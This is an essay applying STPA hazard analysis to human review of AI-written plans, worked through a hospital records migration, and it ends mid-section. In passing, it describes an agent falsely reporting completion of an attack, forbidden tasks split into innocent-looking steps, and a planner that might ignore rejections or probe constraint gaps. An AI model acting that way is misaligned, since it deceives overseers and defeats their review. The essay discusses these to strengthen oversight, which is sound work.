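# STAMP and STPA safety constraints as a template for reviewing AI plans

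## What STAMP and STPA are, and what reviewing an AI plan requires

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of why accidents happen, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method based on it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed both. She published the theory in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and expanded it in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Her central claim is that accidents happen when nothing keeps a system's behaviour within the limits that safety requires, which she calls safety constraints. According to her paper *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), aviation, defence and car companies use STPA widely, and the process industries, such as chemicals, use it less.

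A newer candidate for the method is the plan of action that an AI system writes and that somebody must approve before it runs.

### The reviewer's problem

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system (the planner) to move its patient records to a new server. The planner returns sixty steps, including copying tables, changing permissions, pointing the ward terminals at the new machine and deleting the old files. Before the first step runs, a staff member (the reviewer) has to accept the plan, reject it or send it back. She can read every step and knows what most of them do, but she cannot reconstruct why the sequence works, because the planner may have accounted for thousands of dependencies between programs that nobody on the staff has written down.

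Eric Drexler, who writes on AI and its governance, uses "open agency" to mean an arrangement in which separate systems propose, evaluate and carry out plans. This separation lets the reviewer reject a plan before it is carried out, but the reviewer still needs grounds for rejecting it.

Asking the planner to explain its plan doesn't help her much. She would have to judge the explanation with the same limited knowledge that kept her from judging the plan, and a mistaken planner can produce a fluent justification of its mistake. The hospital's staff could instead start with conditions they can state before seeing any plan. No outsider may gain access to the records, and a doctor must be able to open a patient's file at any hour. A plan that violates either condition is unacceptable, however clever the rest is, and spotting a violation will often take less knowledge than explaining why the plan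 works.

Leveson distinguishes requirements, which come from an organisation's mission, from constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of pursuing it. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, but it must do so without exposing bystanders to toxins. Checking a plan against constraints is therefore narrower than judging whether the plan is good. A plan that moved no records might pass, unless the hospital had listed a failed migration among the outcomes it wants to prevent, which STPA allows. A reviewer who rejected every plan would never let a constraint be broken, just as, in Leveson's example, the surest way to prevent a nuclear bomb from detonating accidentally is not to build it.

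### Accidents as inadequate control

Older methods of safety engineering treat an accident as a chain of events in which each event causes the next. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a pressurised tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure bursts the tank, and the fragments injure people or damage equipment. An engineer who sees the accident this way tries to break a link in the chain by keeping the moisture out, thickening the wall or putting up a barrier. If she knows how often each part fails, she can also combine the figures into a probability for the whole chain. The calculation is sound as long as the parts behave the same way together as they do apart and there is no feedback between them.

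Leveson objects that different investigators can draw different chains for the same accident. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for an approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed R into the flight computer. R was the code for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for why the pilot entered R after requesting Rozo, including that the crew skipped a cross-check, that the chart and the computer identified the same beacon differently, and that no international standard governed navigation databases. Each fully explains the sequence, and the investigator's choice among them determines what gets fixed.

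Her larger objection concerns accidents in which nothing fails. Each part can do what its designers specified, and the parts can still combine to cause a disaster. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability, meaning the probability that it meets its specification over time, on a test bench, but can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what it connects to. A gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but less safe in the mall. In systems theory, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the way the parts interact and only the whole system has it.

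The same is true of a step in a plan. "Delete the old files" is harmless if the new copy is complete and readable but ruinous otherwise, and a reviewer can't tell which from the wording of the step. The hospital's reviewer could approve each of the sixty steps individually and still not know whether the plan is safe.

STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. An accident occurs when a broken part, an outside disturbance or an unforeseen interaction causes the system to violate a safety constraint and no control prevents it. Controls include mechanical interlocks, maintenance procedures, managers' instructions and laws. Component failures are among the things to control. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up, the violated constraint was that hot gas must not escape from a joint in the rocket, and the control was a rubber ring that did not seal the gap. An analyst using STAMP would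 also ask why NASA chose that design, and why engineers' worries about the rings in cold weather did not stop the launch.

### The control loop and the Mars Polar Lander

The basic unit of the theory is a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, issues commands to a process and receives feedback about the process's state through sensors, instruments or reports. It uses that feedback to update its process model, which is its estimate of the current state of the process and of how that state can change. A simple thermostat needs a process model with one or two variables, while air traffic control needs one with many. Leveson adopts four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby: the controller needs a goal, a means of affecting the process, a model of the process and a way of observing its state.

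A controller with a wrong process model will issue harmful commands for seemingly good reasons. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators sent a command to a valve and their panel indicated that the valve had responded, but the wiring detected only that power had reached it.

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 to an error of this kind, and according to Leveson's analysis, no component failed. The lander was to slow its fall with a parachute and then with engines controlled by software. The software had to switch the engines off at touchdown to avoid damaging the spacecraft, and it used sensors on the landing legs to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the movement produced a brief false signal in those sensors. This was normal behaviour for the legs, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest that it was left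 out because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage; its developers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and shut the engines down while the lander was still 40 metres up. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the speed at impact as about 80 kilometres an hour.

Thomas traces the error through the control loop. The feedback indicated touchdown while the lander was still in the air, so the process model showed it on the ground, and the controller shut off the descent engines. That command would have been correct after landing but was fatal during descent. It violated the constraint that the descent engines must remain on until the spacecraft reaches the surface. Leveson also states the constraint more broadly, as a limit on the force with which the spacecraft may hit the planet. The broad wording is safer to give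 a reviewer because it covers failures beyond that one command, such as a parachute that never opens or an engine that runs out of fuel.

A reviewer who compared the lander's software with its requirements line by line would have approved it, but starting from the constraint would have given them reason to ask what besides the ground could set off the touchdown signal. Answering that question required a fact about the legs that they could not have worked out from the constraint alone.

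A reviewer also cannot ensure safety by requiring every plan to halt at the first sign of trouble. Leveson describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England whose programmers were told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. This was safe in most states of the plant. But one day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It followed its instructions and kept the flow low, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

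### The four steps of STPA

STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents occur and contains no procedure. STPA supplies one, for use before anything has gone wrong. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, the hazards that lead to them and the constraints that rule the hazards out.
2. Model the control structure: which controllers command which processes, and what feedback they receive.
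3. Identify unsafe control actions: the commands that would lead to a hazard in some context, whether through being present, absent, mistimed or of the wrong duration.
4. Identify loss scenarios: the reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect.

Analysts repeat these steps because the later ones often reveal hazards missing from the first list. The constraints follow from the losses and hazards by a short derivation that doesn't refer to any individual component, so a hospital could in principle write them before its planner has proposed anything.

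### What the analyst still has to understand

People still need to understand a system to certify it with STPA, although they can leave out a good deal of detail. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep individual components out of the list of hazards and to begin the control structure at a very abstract level, where a controller is little more than a box with commands going out and feedback coming in. Analysts can draw this structure without knowing how the controller works internally. But they have to get the commands and feedback right, and they also need to know what each command does to the process in each of its possible states.

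That knowledge can go out of date without anyone noticing. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were warming it up after maintenance. Leveson points out that the protective devices worked as designed. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used for the warming, could not react with the catalyst. Scientists' tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Hazard analysts at the plant shared the mistaken belief, and an analyst who holds it has little reason to put a constraint on the warming, whatever method she uses.

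When reviewing a plan, the reviewer can ignore the planner's internal reasoning, but she needs a model of the process the plan acts on, including how each step affects the records, the permissions and the ward terminals. That model can be her own or come from a source other than the planner. Some plans will act on processes that only the planner understands, such as a chemical synthesis that no laboratory has tried. The reviewer can still say which outcomes are unacceptable, but she cannot tell which steps lead to them, and STPA will not help her until somebody learns more about the chemistry.

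Leveson also says that anyone who supervises automation needs a model of the automated controller as well as of the process. The pilots at Cali, for example, did not understand how their computer labelled beacons. The supervisor needs to know how the automation will behave. Even without a model of the AI, a reviewer can learn much of this from a written plan, because it lists the actions in advance, but only as long as the system carrying out the plan keeps to it.

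A planner remains part of the control loop even when a human approves its plans. Developers of software that only advises an operator sometimes argue that it is not safety-critical because it issues no commands. Leveson rejected this argument in 2004 because such software controls the process indirectly, must contain a model of the process, and can have errors that lead to accidents.

### The approach reaches AI

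Roel Dobbe, who trained in control engineering and teaches at Delft University of Technology, applied Leveson's work to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He paired each of her lessons with an implication for AI systems. Developers should look for hazards at the level of the whole system, because reliable components do not make a system safe. Designers, operators and the people affected need compatible mental models of what the system does, because operators' errors are a product of their environment. He recommended STPA for AI software. His *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applied system safety to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of AI risks that a large group of experts wrote for governments. Dobbe's projects concern energy systems, public administration and healthcare, where the system to analyse includes agencies and citizens as well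 as the software.

Leveson mentions AI in only one sentence of her 2026 paper, where she says that introducing it into process control will worsen the difficulties operators already have with automation.

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to reviewing plans. The four researchers, from the Battelle Memorial Institute, presented their proposal in the "blue sky ideas" track of AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They start from how safety-critical industries deal with people. An airline can respond to a pilot's mistake by blaming and retraining the pilot, or it can assume that pilots will always make mistakes and design the cockpit and procedures so that mistakes do little harm. The researchers compare training AI models to behave well with retraining the pilot. They want engineers to also work on the agent's surroundings, on the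 assumption that the agent is unreliable.

Several of the weaknesses they list would defeat a reviewer who reads each step in isolation or takes the planner's word. A forbidden task can arrive as a series of steps that each look innocuous, which they call a mosaic. An agent assigned a five-step cyber-attack may succeed after completing only the first and last steps, yet report that it completed all five. Another of their examples, a software command labeled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon, would trouble even a reviewer who checks constraints. A check based on the label would let the command through, so here too the reviewer needs to know the process.

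Two of the remedies that Bellay and colleagues propose apply directly to plans. One is an "envisioning" step after planning, in which the agent considers what could result from carrying out all the proposed actions, what happens if one of them fails, whether that failure would breach policy, and what would reduce the risk. The other is to translate plans into structures that an auditor can inspect, such as behaviour trees, which lay out an agent's actions and the conditions under which it takes each one. Bellay and colleagues report no experiment and do not work through an STPA of an actual agent, so their proposal is a research direction and not yet evidence that the approach works. Their premise that generative models only correlate is also dated, though the case for safeguards outside the agent does not depend on it.

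The envisioning step has a weakness as a form of review because the agent performs it on its own plan. An agent that misjudged the consequences when it wrote the plan may misjudge them again, and Bellay and colleagues warn that a model interpreting its own output can become biased. Their questions would be more useful if a separate reviewer asked them, especially if the planner searches for gaps in the constraints. Bellay and colleagues also doubt that an agent with partial knowledge of a changing environment can write a complete plan that needs no checks or revisions along the way. If they are right, the agent may not carry out the same sixty steps that the hospital's reviewer approved.

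## Deriving safety constraints from losses and hazards

The derivation starts from the people who stand to lose something if a plan goes wrong.

### Choosing the losses

Leveson and Thomas count any outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable as a loss. Stakeholders include a system's users, operators, producers and customers. Analysts ask what each stakeholder values or wants from the system, then restate each answer as a loss. For example, if stakeholders want a plant to supply electricity, the analysts list "loss of power generation". Most lists include deaths and injuries, but they can also include a leaked file or an unhappy customer.

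Some lists of losses include harm to parties who take no part in the planning. Leveson reproduces one for a mission to the outer planets. Besides harm to people and loss of data, it includes killing or mutating any organisms living on a moon, leading a later mission to mistake microbes from Earth for native life, and making another mission fail, for instance by overusing shared antennas.

Stakeholders can rank the losses. In Leveson's example of a robot that services the space shuttle's heat tiles, loss of the shuttle and its crew ranks highest and damage to the robot ranks lowest. Under a policy modelled on NASA's, the designers must eliminate or mitigate every hazard that could injure people or damage the shuttle, but they need only make a reasonable effort to do so for hazards that could damage just the robot or nearby objects.

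Causes such as "brake failure" and "human error" don't belong on the list of losses. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to write down any losses they deliberately exclude.

### Stating the hazards

Whether a loss occurs can depend on things that nobody on the project controls. A release from a nuclear plant may kill people if a city lies nearby and the wind blows towards it. The plant's engineers can't control the wind, and perhaps not the location of the city, but they can control the release. Analysts therefore draw a boundary around the parts of the world that the designers can influence, which they call the system, and treat everything else as its environment. Leveson writes the relationship as:

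hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the environment is at its worst.

Analysts choose where to draw the system boundary. A chemical plant's designers would usually draw it around the plant and name the uncontrolled release of chemicals as the hazard. A local government could draw it more widely, because it can also decide how close to the plant people may live and how to evacuate them.

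In STPA, a mountain in an aircraft's path is part of the environment, and the hazard is the aircraft flying too close to it. Everyday aviation language would call the mountain itself a hazard. An engine failure is a cause, not a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes at this stage makes other causes easy to overlook. For example, an analyst who wrote "brake failure" would look for broken brakes and might never consider that the software could apply working brakes too late.

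A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in. Leveson rejects the common definition of a hazard as anything that "can lead to an accident" because it would include every aircraft in flight, and an air transport system can't avoid flying aircraft. Designers can, however, try to prevent two aircraft from coming closer together than the minimum separation.

Leveson and Thomas give a template for writing a hazard, which is to name the system, state the condition, and list the losses it leads to. They advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazards are meant to define what is unsafe. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight", for example, doesn't specify what to prevent. They also suggest combining hazards if the list grows beyond about seven to ten, because gaps are harder to see in a long list.

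### Turning hazards into constraints

The next step, turning a hazard into a safety constraint, is almost mechanical. Leveson and Thomas take the hazard that aircraft violate minimum separation standards, which they link to loss of life, damage to the aircraft, mission failure and loss of customer satisfaction. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards from other aircraft and objects. The constraint keeps the hazard's links to losses, so anyone who later asks why it exists can trace it to something a stakeholder wanted to protect.

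A second form of constraint applies when prevention fails. It follows the pattern "if the hazard occurs, then [whatever would prevent or reduce the loss]." For example, if aircraft come too close, something must detect the violation and act to prevent a collision.

Neither form prescribes a solution. The second aircraft constraint doesn't mention a collision-avoidance system, because choosing one this early could hide a better option. Eclipse's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, a guide to using STPA on software, likewise advises stating what needs to be true without saying how to achieve it. This lets a reviewer apply the same constraint to two plans that work differently.

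In a large analysis, engineers can break a hazard into more specific ones by asking what they need to control to prevent it. An aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground may have slowed down too little, accelerated too much or steered the wrong way. To prevent the first of these, a constraint requires the aircraft to slow at or above a minimum rate within a set time of landing. Leveson and Thomas leave the rate and the time blank for the engineers to fill in.

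Constraints can also conflict. Leveson derives one constraint that train doors open only when the train has stopped at a platform, and another that passengers must be able to get out between stations in an emergency. She resolves the conflict by adding an exception for emergencies to the first constraint. Designers have more options for resolving such conflicts when they find them early.

### The hospital's medication records

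A smaller version of the hospital's migration is enough to show the derivation at work. An AI planner proposes twelve steps for moving the medication records, which show what each patient takes and in what dose, to a new system over a weekend. The staff write their constraints before reading the plan. They agree on three losses:

- L-1: harm to a patient
- L-2: disclosure of records
- L-3: permanent loss of records

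They draw the boundary around both record systems, the backups, the accounts that give access, the wards that use the records, and whoever or whatever carries out the plan. Patients' illnesses and outside intruders belong to the environment. Including the wards gives the hospital more ways to prevent harm. For example, nurses could print the medication charts on Friday afternoon, an option that would be easy to miss if the boundary enclosed only the computers.

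The staff then state three hazards and derive two constraints from each.

| Hazard | Losses | Constraint to prevent it | Constraint if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1: Clinicians rely on incomplete or outdated medication records. | L-1 | SC-1: The medication records that clinicians rely on must be complete and up to date. | SC-4: If clinicians are relying on incomplete or outdated records, the hospital must detect this and give them the right information before it affects treatment. |
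| H-2: Unauthorised people can read medication records. | L-2 | SC-2: Only authorised people may be able to read medication records. | SC-5: If unauthorised people can read records, the hospital must detect this, close off their access and limit the disclosure. |
| H-3: A person or program can overwrite the only intact copy of the records. | L-1, L-3 | SC-3: No person or program may be able to overwrite the only intact copy of the records. | SC-6: If a person or program can overwrite the only intact copy, the hospital must detect this and protect the copy before anything overwrites it. |

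A record that nobody can open counts as incomplete, because otherwise a plan could satisfy SC-1 by switching the system off until Monday. The hospital may also face a conflict like the one over the train doors. Locking every account during the move would help satisfy SC-2 but leave the night doctor without a chart.

The six constraints are about clinicians, records, copies and access. They don't mention the planner, its reasons or its twelve steps, so they would apply unchanged to a plan from a human contractor. To use them, the reviewer has to know what the hospital means by "authorised", "complete" and "intact" and how each step affects the records, but not why the planner put step seven before step eight.

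But she can't test SC-1 as it stands, because she can't directly observe what every clinician is relying on. Eclipse notes that constraints at this level are not meant to be verifiable. Analysts derive testable constraints in STPA's later steps, after identifying the unsafe control actions.

### Assuming the worst environment

Suppose the plan puts an unprotected copy of the records in a public folder for ten minutes at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The planner could argue, perhaps correctly, that nobody is likely to look there then. Under STPA's definition of a hazard, the reviewer must assume that somebody will. The open folder is an instance of H-2, and the plan violates SC-2 even if nobody looks. For H-1, the reviewer assumes that a doctor changes a prescription just after the copying starts and that a nurse gives the next dose from the old version. For H-3, she assumes that some program will write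 to the disk holding the last good copy.

Because she assumes the worst case, she doesn't need to estimate how likely any of this is. Leveson objects that the probabilities used in older methods require failures to follow a statistical pattern, and that those of software and people don't. If the program that converts the hospital's records misreads a certain date format, it will misread every date in that format, and there is no failure rate to look up. Estimates for hardware can also be badly wrong. The maker of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

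The hospital's plan will run once, so it has no history from which to calculate a rate. The reviewer could ask the planner for a probability, but she would then be relying on the reasoning she can't check. In her 2026 paper, Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, instead of by the probability and severity of failures. Under that definition, the reviewer asks what would stop an unauthorised person from opening the folder, and finds that nothing would.

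The drawback of leaving out probabilities is that a ten-minute exposure and a two-day one count equally as violations of SC-2. If every workable plan violates some constraint, the ranking of losses can help the hospital decide which violation would be worst, but not which is most likely to do harm. The worst case also needs a limit, because almost any state can end badly in some imaginable circumstances. Even keeping medication records on a computer might then count as a hazard. The limit comes from the rule that a hazard must be a state the system never needs to be in, though people can disagree about what a system needs.

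### Losses and hazards that nobody listed

The most serious objection to the derivation is that it produces no constraints for a loss that nobody thought of. If the plan rents extra computing power for the weekend and leaves the hospital with a ruinous bill, it could still satisfy all six constraints. Financial loss isn't on the list of losses, so the derivation includes no hazards that lead to it and no constraints to prevent it.

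STPA has no procedure that would reveal the omission. Leveson writes that "no tools exist for identifying hazards" and that identifying them depends on expertise and subjective judgement. In her view, no set of hazards is right or wrong, and stakeholders agree on which ones are important to avoid. By that standard, the hospital's list is acceptable until the omission leads to a loss.

She replies that this part of the analysis is usually not difficult, and that most of the mistakes and effort come later. Lists of losses tend to be short because their entries are general. Leveson and Thomas list two losses for an aircraft, two for a car and four for a nuclear power plant, and the systems they analyse seldom need more than a dozen hazards. Companies in the same industry can reuse a list with small changes. Sometimes a government sets the list. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires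 producers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, including an accidental nuclear explosion and inadequate security.

General entries also cover causes that nobody has imagined. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* accepts that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argues that a thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accident. Leveson gives an example of a safety constraint for a reactor: the pressure must never exceed a particular value. The analysts at Moerdijk could have written that constraint despite their mistaken belief about the catalyst. They still would not have known that warming the reactor was dangerous, but they would have had a reason to ask what could stop a rise in pressure, whatever its cause.

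The reply works better for a missing hazard than for a missing loss. The hospital's list is missing a hazard. Suppose the conversion turns micrograms into milligrams. Every record is still complete and up to date, but every affected dose is a thousand times too high. H-1 as worded doesn't cover this, but L-1 does, so an analyst who keeps asking how the records could harm a patient has a good chance of finding it. She could also borrow from Leveson and Thomas's list for radiation therapy, which includes the wrong dose and the wrong patient. The hospital can then widen H-1 to cover incorrect records, and SC-1 will require them to be complete, correct and up to date. Starting from the three losses would not lead her to the computing bill in the same way.

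Analysts are especially likely to miss a loss when it falls on someone they didn't consult. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The device disabled cars on the local ferries, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks could pull the cars off. The company was thinking about theft and had little reason to include "loss of ferry service" among its losses, although the ferry operator would have ranked it near the top.

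One partial remedy is a constraint against side effects. Leveson's hazards for TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, include interference with other safety-related systems on the aircraft. A hospital could similarly require that the migration not disrupt any other clinical system. This would protect the laboratory's computers even if nobody had thought about them. But somebody still has to decide what counts as disruption. The designers of TCAS had to refine their ban on interfering with ground control into separate limits for radar, distance-measuring equipment and radio. It also helps to record what the review leaves out. If the staff write "cost is outside this review", a manager who sees that the plan has passed will know that somebody else must check the cost.

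### Narrow and general-purpose planners

The list is easier to complete for a planner that always does the same job. Leveson makes a similar point with an automated door. Wherever it is installed, the door must not close on a person in the doorway. In a building, it should also open on request in case of fire. On a moving train, opening on request could kill someone. An analyst who studied only the door could not tell whether to require it to open on request.

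When a planner does only one kind of work, such as migrating medication records or managing calendars, the stakeholders, systems and possible harms stay much the same from one job to the next. Staff can keep one list of hazards and add to it whenever a plan surprises them. A general-purpose planner may move medication records on Friday and order laboratory chemicals on Monday. Harm to people is a loss in both jobs, but a hazard about outdated prescriptions doesn't help a reviewer who is worried about two chemicals reacting in a storeroom. Leveson similarly doubts that any universal set of requirements fits every organisation's safety controls, apart from a few that are too general to be very useful.

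A general-purpose planner also makes the boundary harder to draw. Its developer controls the model's training and which tools it can use but doesn't know which of the hospital's disks holds the last intact copy, while the hospital knows this but can't change the model. Eclipse points out that losses may only have meaning at a level above the software, because software does harm only when it runs in a particular setting. The developer can therefore write constraints that apply everywhere but has to leave the rest to the people who know each setting.

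*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that the safety frameworks of companies developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, mentioned only unstructured ways of identifying hazards. STPA would give these companies a structured method, but they would still not know every setting in which customers will use a model. The paper called for further work on STPA's costs and benefits to inform decisions about adopting it.

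The hospital's reviewer has an easier task than the developer because she needs a list for only one job. Her main difficulty is that the planner may bring in something the job didn't seem to involve, such as storage rented from an outside company whose employees could read the records. She can't foresee every addition, but she can send back any plan that acts on something outside the boundary and ask the staff to repeat the first step of STPA with the new element included. To do this, she needs a plan that shows what each step acts on.

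## Mapping control and finding the unsafe steps in a plan

The hospital's staff now have six constraints on the medication records, but the reviewer doesn't yet know which of the plan's twelve steps could violate them. STPA's second step is to map who or what can act on the records. The third is to work out when each of their commands would do harm.

### The control structure

Leveson and Thomas draw a control structure as boxes joined by arrows. Controllers with more authority sit higher on the page, command arrows point down, and feedback arrows point up. The hospital's structure needs five boxes: the reviewer, the planner, the software that executes the plan, the database and the clinicians. The database box covers the old and new record systems and the ward terminals connected to them. The table lists each pair of boxes in which one controls the other.

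| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Planner | Set the task; approve, reject or return the plan | The plan; progress reports |
| Planner | Executing software | Run the approved steps | Steps completed; errors |
| Executing software | Database | Copy records; set permissions; lock the old system; switch the terminals to the new one | Record counts; error messages |
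| Clinicians | Database | Enter and change prescriptions | Medication lists on the terminals |
| Reviewer | Executing software | Halt | Log of the steps run |
| Reviewer | Clinicians | Use paper charts; return to the terminals | Reports of missing charts or wrong doses |

The planner is both a controller and a controlled process. It controls the executing software by giving it steps to run, while the reviewer controls the planner by setting its task and ruling on its plan. Likewise, an aircraft's automation commands the aircraft's physical systems and takes commands from the flight crew. The submitted plan is feedback to the reviewer about what the planner intends, and once she approves it, it becomes a command to the executing software. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing feedback with a command usually does little damage to the analysis, because STPA's fourth step examines faulty feedback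 and would reveal the same problem.

An arrow from the reviewer to the planner means only that the hospital has provided a way to send the command, not that the planner will obey it. The planner might ignore a rejection, or the executing software might run a step that nobody approved. Analysts look for such cases in the later steps of STPA. A persuasive plan can influence the reviewer, but this doesn't give the planner control over her, just as pilots who declare an emergency get a response from air traffic control but have no authority over it.

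Drawing the control structure can expose flaws before anyone analyses individual commands. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that lack the feedback they need to choose safe commands, and pairs of controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same process. The hospital's clinicians and the executing software are such a pair, because both write to the database and neither receives any information from the other. A doctor who changes a dose at 2 a.m. on Saturday cannot know that the software copied that patient's record five minutes earlier.

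The reviewer's "halt" command goes straight to the executing software. Without it, she would have to rely on the planner to pass on her request to stop. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar bypass in aircraft, where pilots normally brake through the automation but may be able to work the brakes directly in an emergency.

An analyst can also use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. An aircraft's braking computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs wheel speeds or other data that show when the aircraft is skidding. The hospital's executing software must switch the terminals only when the new system holds every record correctly, so it needs feedback on whether the old and new copies match. Record counts and error messages can't establish this. Some program has to compare the copies record by record, a check known as reconciliation, and return the result.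 If none of the twelve steps does so, the reviewer has already found an omission.

The "clinicians" box combines dozens of people, just as Leveson and Thomas treat two or three pilots as one flight crew. The staff can divide the box later, but even a more detailed control structure would generally leave out physical layout, because it shows commands and information. If the new system and its backup sat in the same cabinet, a burst pipe could destroy both, and nothing in the table would show that risk.

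### Four ways a command can be unsafe

To find the unsafe control actions, the analyst takes each command in the control structure, assumes the worst environment and considers four possibilities:

1. The controller doesn't give the command.
2. The controller gives the command.
3. The controller gives the command too early, too late or out of order.
4. The controller stops the command too soon or applies it for too long.

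Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, and they treat a command with the wrong strength or direction as a form of the second category. Their claim covers only the ways a command can go wrong, so the analyst still has to find the contexts in which each would be hazardous.

The main example is the autobrake on an airliner, which the crew arm before landing so that it applies the wheel brakes after touchdown. If it doesn't brake after landing, the aircraft may not slow down enough. If it brakes during a normal take-off, the aircraft may not gain speed, or may slow down after V1, the speed beyond which the crew should no longer abandon the take-off. It can also brake too late, or release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Even when it brakes at the right time, it can brake too weakly, or harder on one side and turn the aircraft off course.

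The same brake command can be safe or dangerous depending on the circumstances. Leveson and Thomas therefore require an analyst to write each unsafe control action with five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and a link to a hazard. In one of their examples, the autobrake (controller) provides (type) the brake command (command) during a normal take-off (context), with a link to the hazard of slowing down after V1. If a dangerous command fits none of the listed hazards, the list may be incomplete, and the analyst should consider adding a new hazard.

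The context should describe the actual state of the system, but beginners often give an outcome or a cause instead. "The autobrake brakes, resulting in a collision" gives the outcome but not the circumstances, so an engineer can't tell when to forbid braking. "The autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" gives a possible cause, which belongs in STPA's fourth step. The rule helps someone reviewing an AI's plan, because she can judge a command against the state of the records without knowing what the planner believed about them.

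### The switch-over step

The most delicate command in the hospital's plan switches the ward terminals from the old record system to the new one. The table applies the four types to this command. The controller in each case is the executing software.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It doesn't switch the terminals when the old system is locked and the wards have no paper charts. | H-1 (clinicians rely on incomplete, incorrect or outdated records) |
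| Given | It switches the terminals when records are missing from the new system. | H-1 |
| Given, with the wrong target | It switches the terminals to a test copy when the wards need the live records. | H-1 |
| Too early | It switches the terminals before copying the latest prescriptions. | H-1 |
| Out of order | It switches the terminals before restricting who can read the new system. | H-2 (unauthorised people can read records) |
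| Too late | It switches the terminals after the wards have run out of room on their paper charts. | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon | It stops after switching half the terminals on a ward. | H-1 |
| Applied too long | It keeps switching terminals after clinicians report wrong doses in the new system. | H-1 |

The last two rows apply only if the software switches the terminals one by one. If a single command switched them all at once, it would have no duration, and the analyst would mark the fourth type "not applicable". Leveson and Thomas do this for the command that powers off the braking computer, but they also advise rechecking such entries. If the software switches the terminals one by one and stops halfway through a ward, a doctor could enter a new dose in the new system while a nurse reads the previous dose from the old one.

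An analyst should keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists. Pilots can brake by hand if the autobrake fails, but Leveson and Thomas still list the failure to brake, because in the worst case the manual system might not work either. Likewise, the hospital's reviewer should list a premature switch-over even if someone could restore the old system afterwards.

### Context tables

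The analyst who filled in that table had to think of each context herself and could easily have missed one. Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the handbook, developed a more systematic procedure in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013). The procedure breaks a context down into variables, each with a set of possible values. The analyst takes the variables from the hazards, lists every combination of their values, and decides for each combination whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be.

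Thomas introduces the procedure with train doors, an example Leveson also used to show how constraints can conflict. The analyst uses the hazards to identify three variables: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. If the train has stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency, opening the doors is hazardous. If there is an emergency, the controller should open them, but opening them too late is hazardous, so Thomas adds columns for timing.

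He also recommends recording why the analyst judged a combination harmless. An earlier report with the same title, Thomas (2012), illustrates how this judgement depends on the list of hazards. Leaving the doors shut at a routine stop leads to none of them, so the table marks it as not hazardous. If the stakeholders had counted inconvenience to passengers as a loss, it would be hazardous.

Thomas then applied the method to a valve in a nuclear power plant, on the pipe that carries steam from a steam generator to the turbine. Closing the valve isolates a leak but also removes one way of cooling the reactor. His table used four variables: whether a tube in the steam generator had ruptured, whether the pipe feeding water to the generator was leaking, whether the steam pipe was leaking, and whether the plant's other cooling systems were adequate. Each variable had two values, which gave 16 contexts.

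In seven of the contexts, those where something had ruptured or leaked and the other cooling was inadequate, closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reported that earlier safety analyses of the valve might not have considered these cases. He tentatively suggested leaving the valve open if only the tube had ruptured, and closing it in the other six. Existing controllers could close the valve automatically after any rupture, regardless of the state of the other cooling systems. This case study was by the method's own inventor, who said experts should review his solutions. Still, it shows that working through a table of 16 contexts led to questions that specialists in a heavily studied kind of machine may not have asked.

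### The switch-over in 24 contexts

The hospital's switch-over can have a table of the same kind, with four variables:

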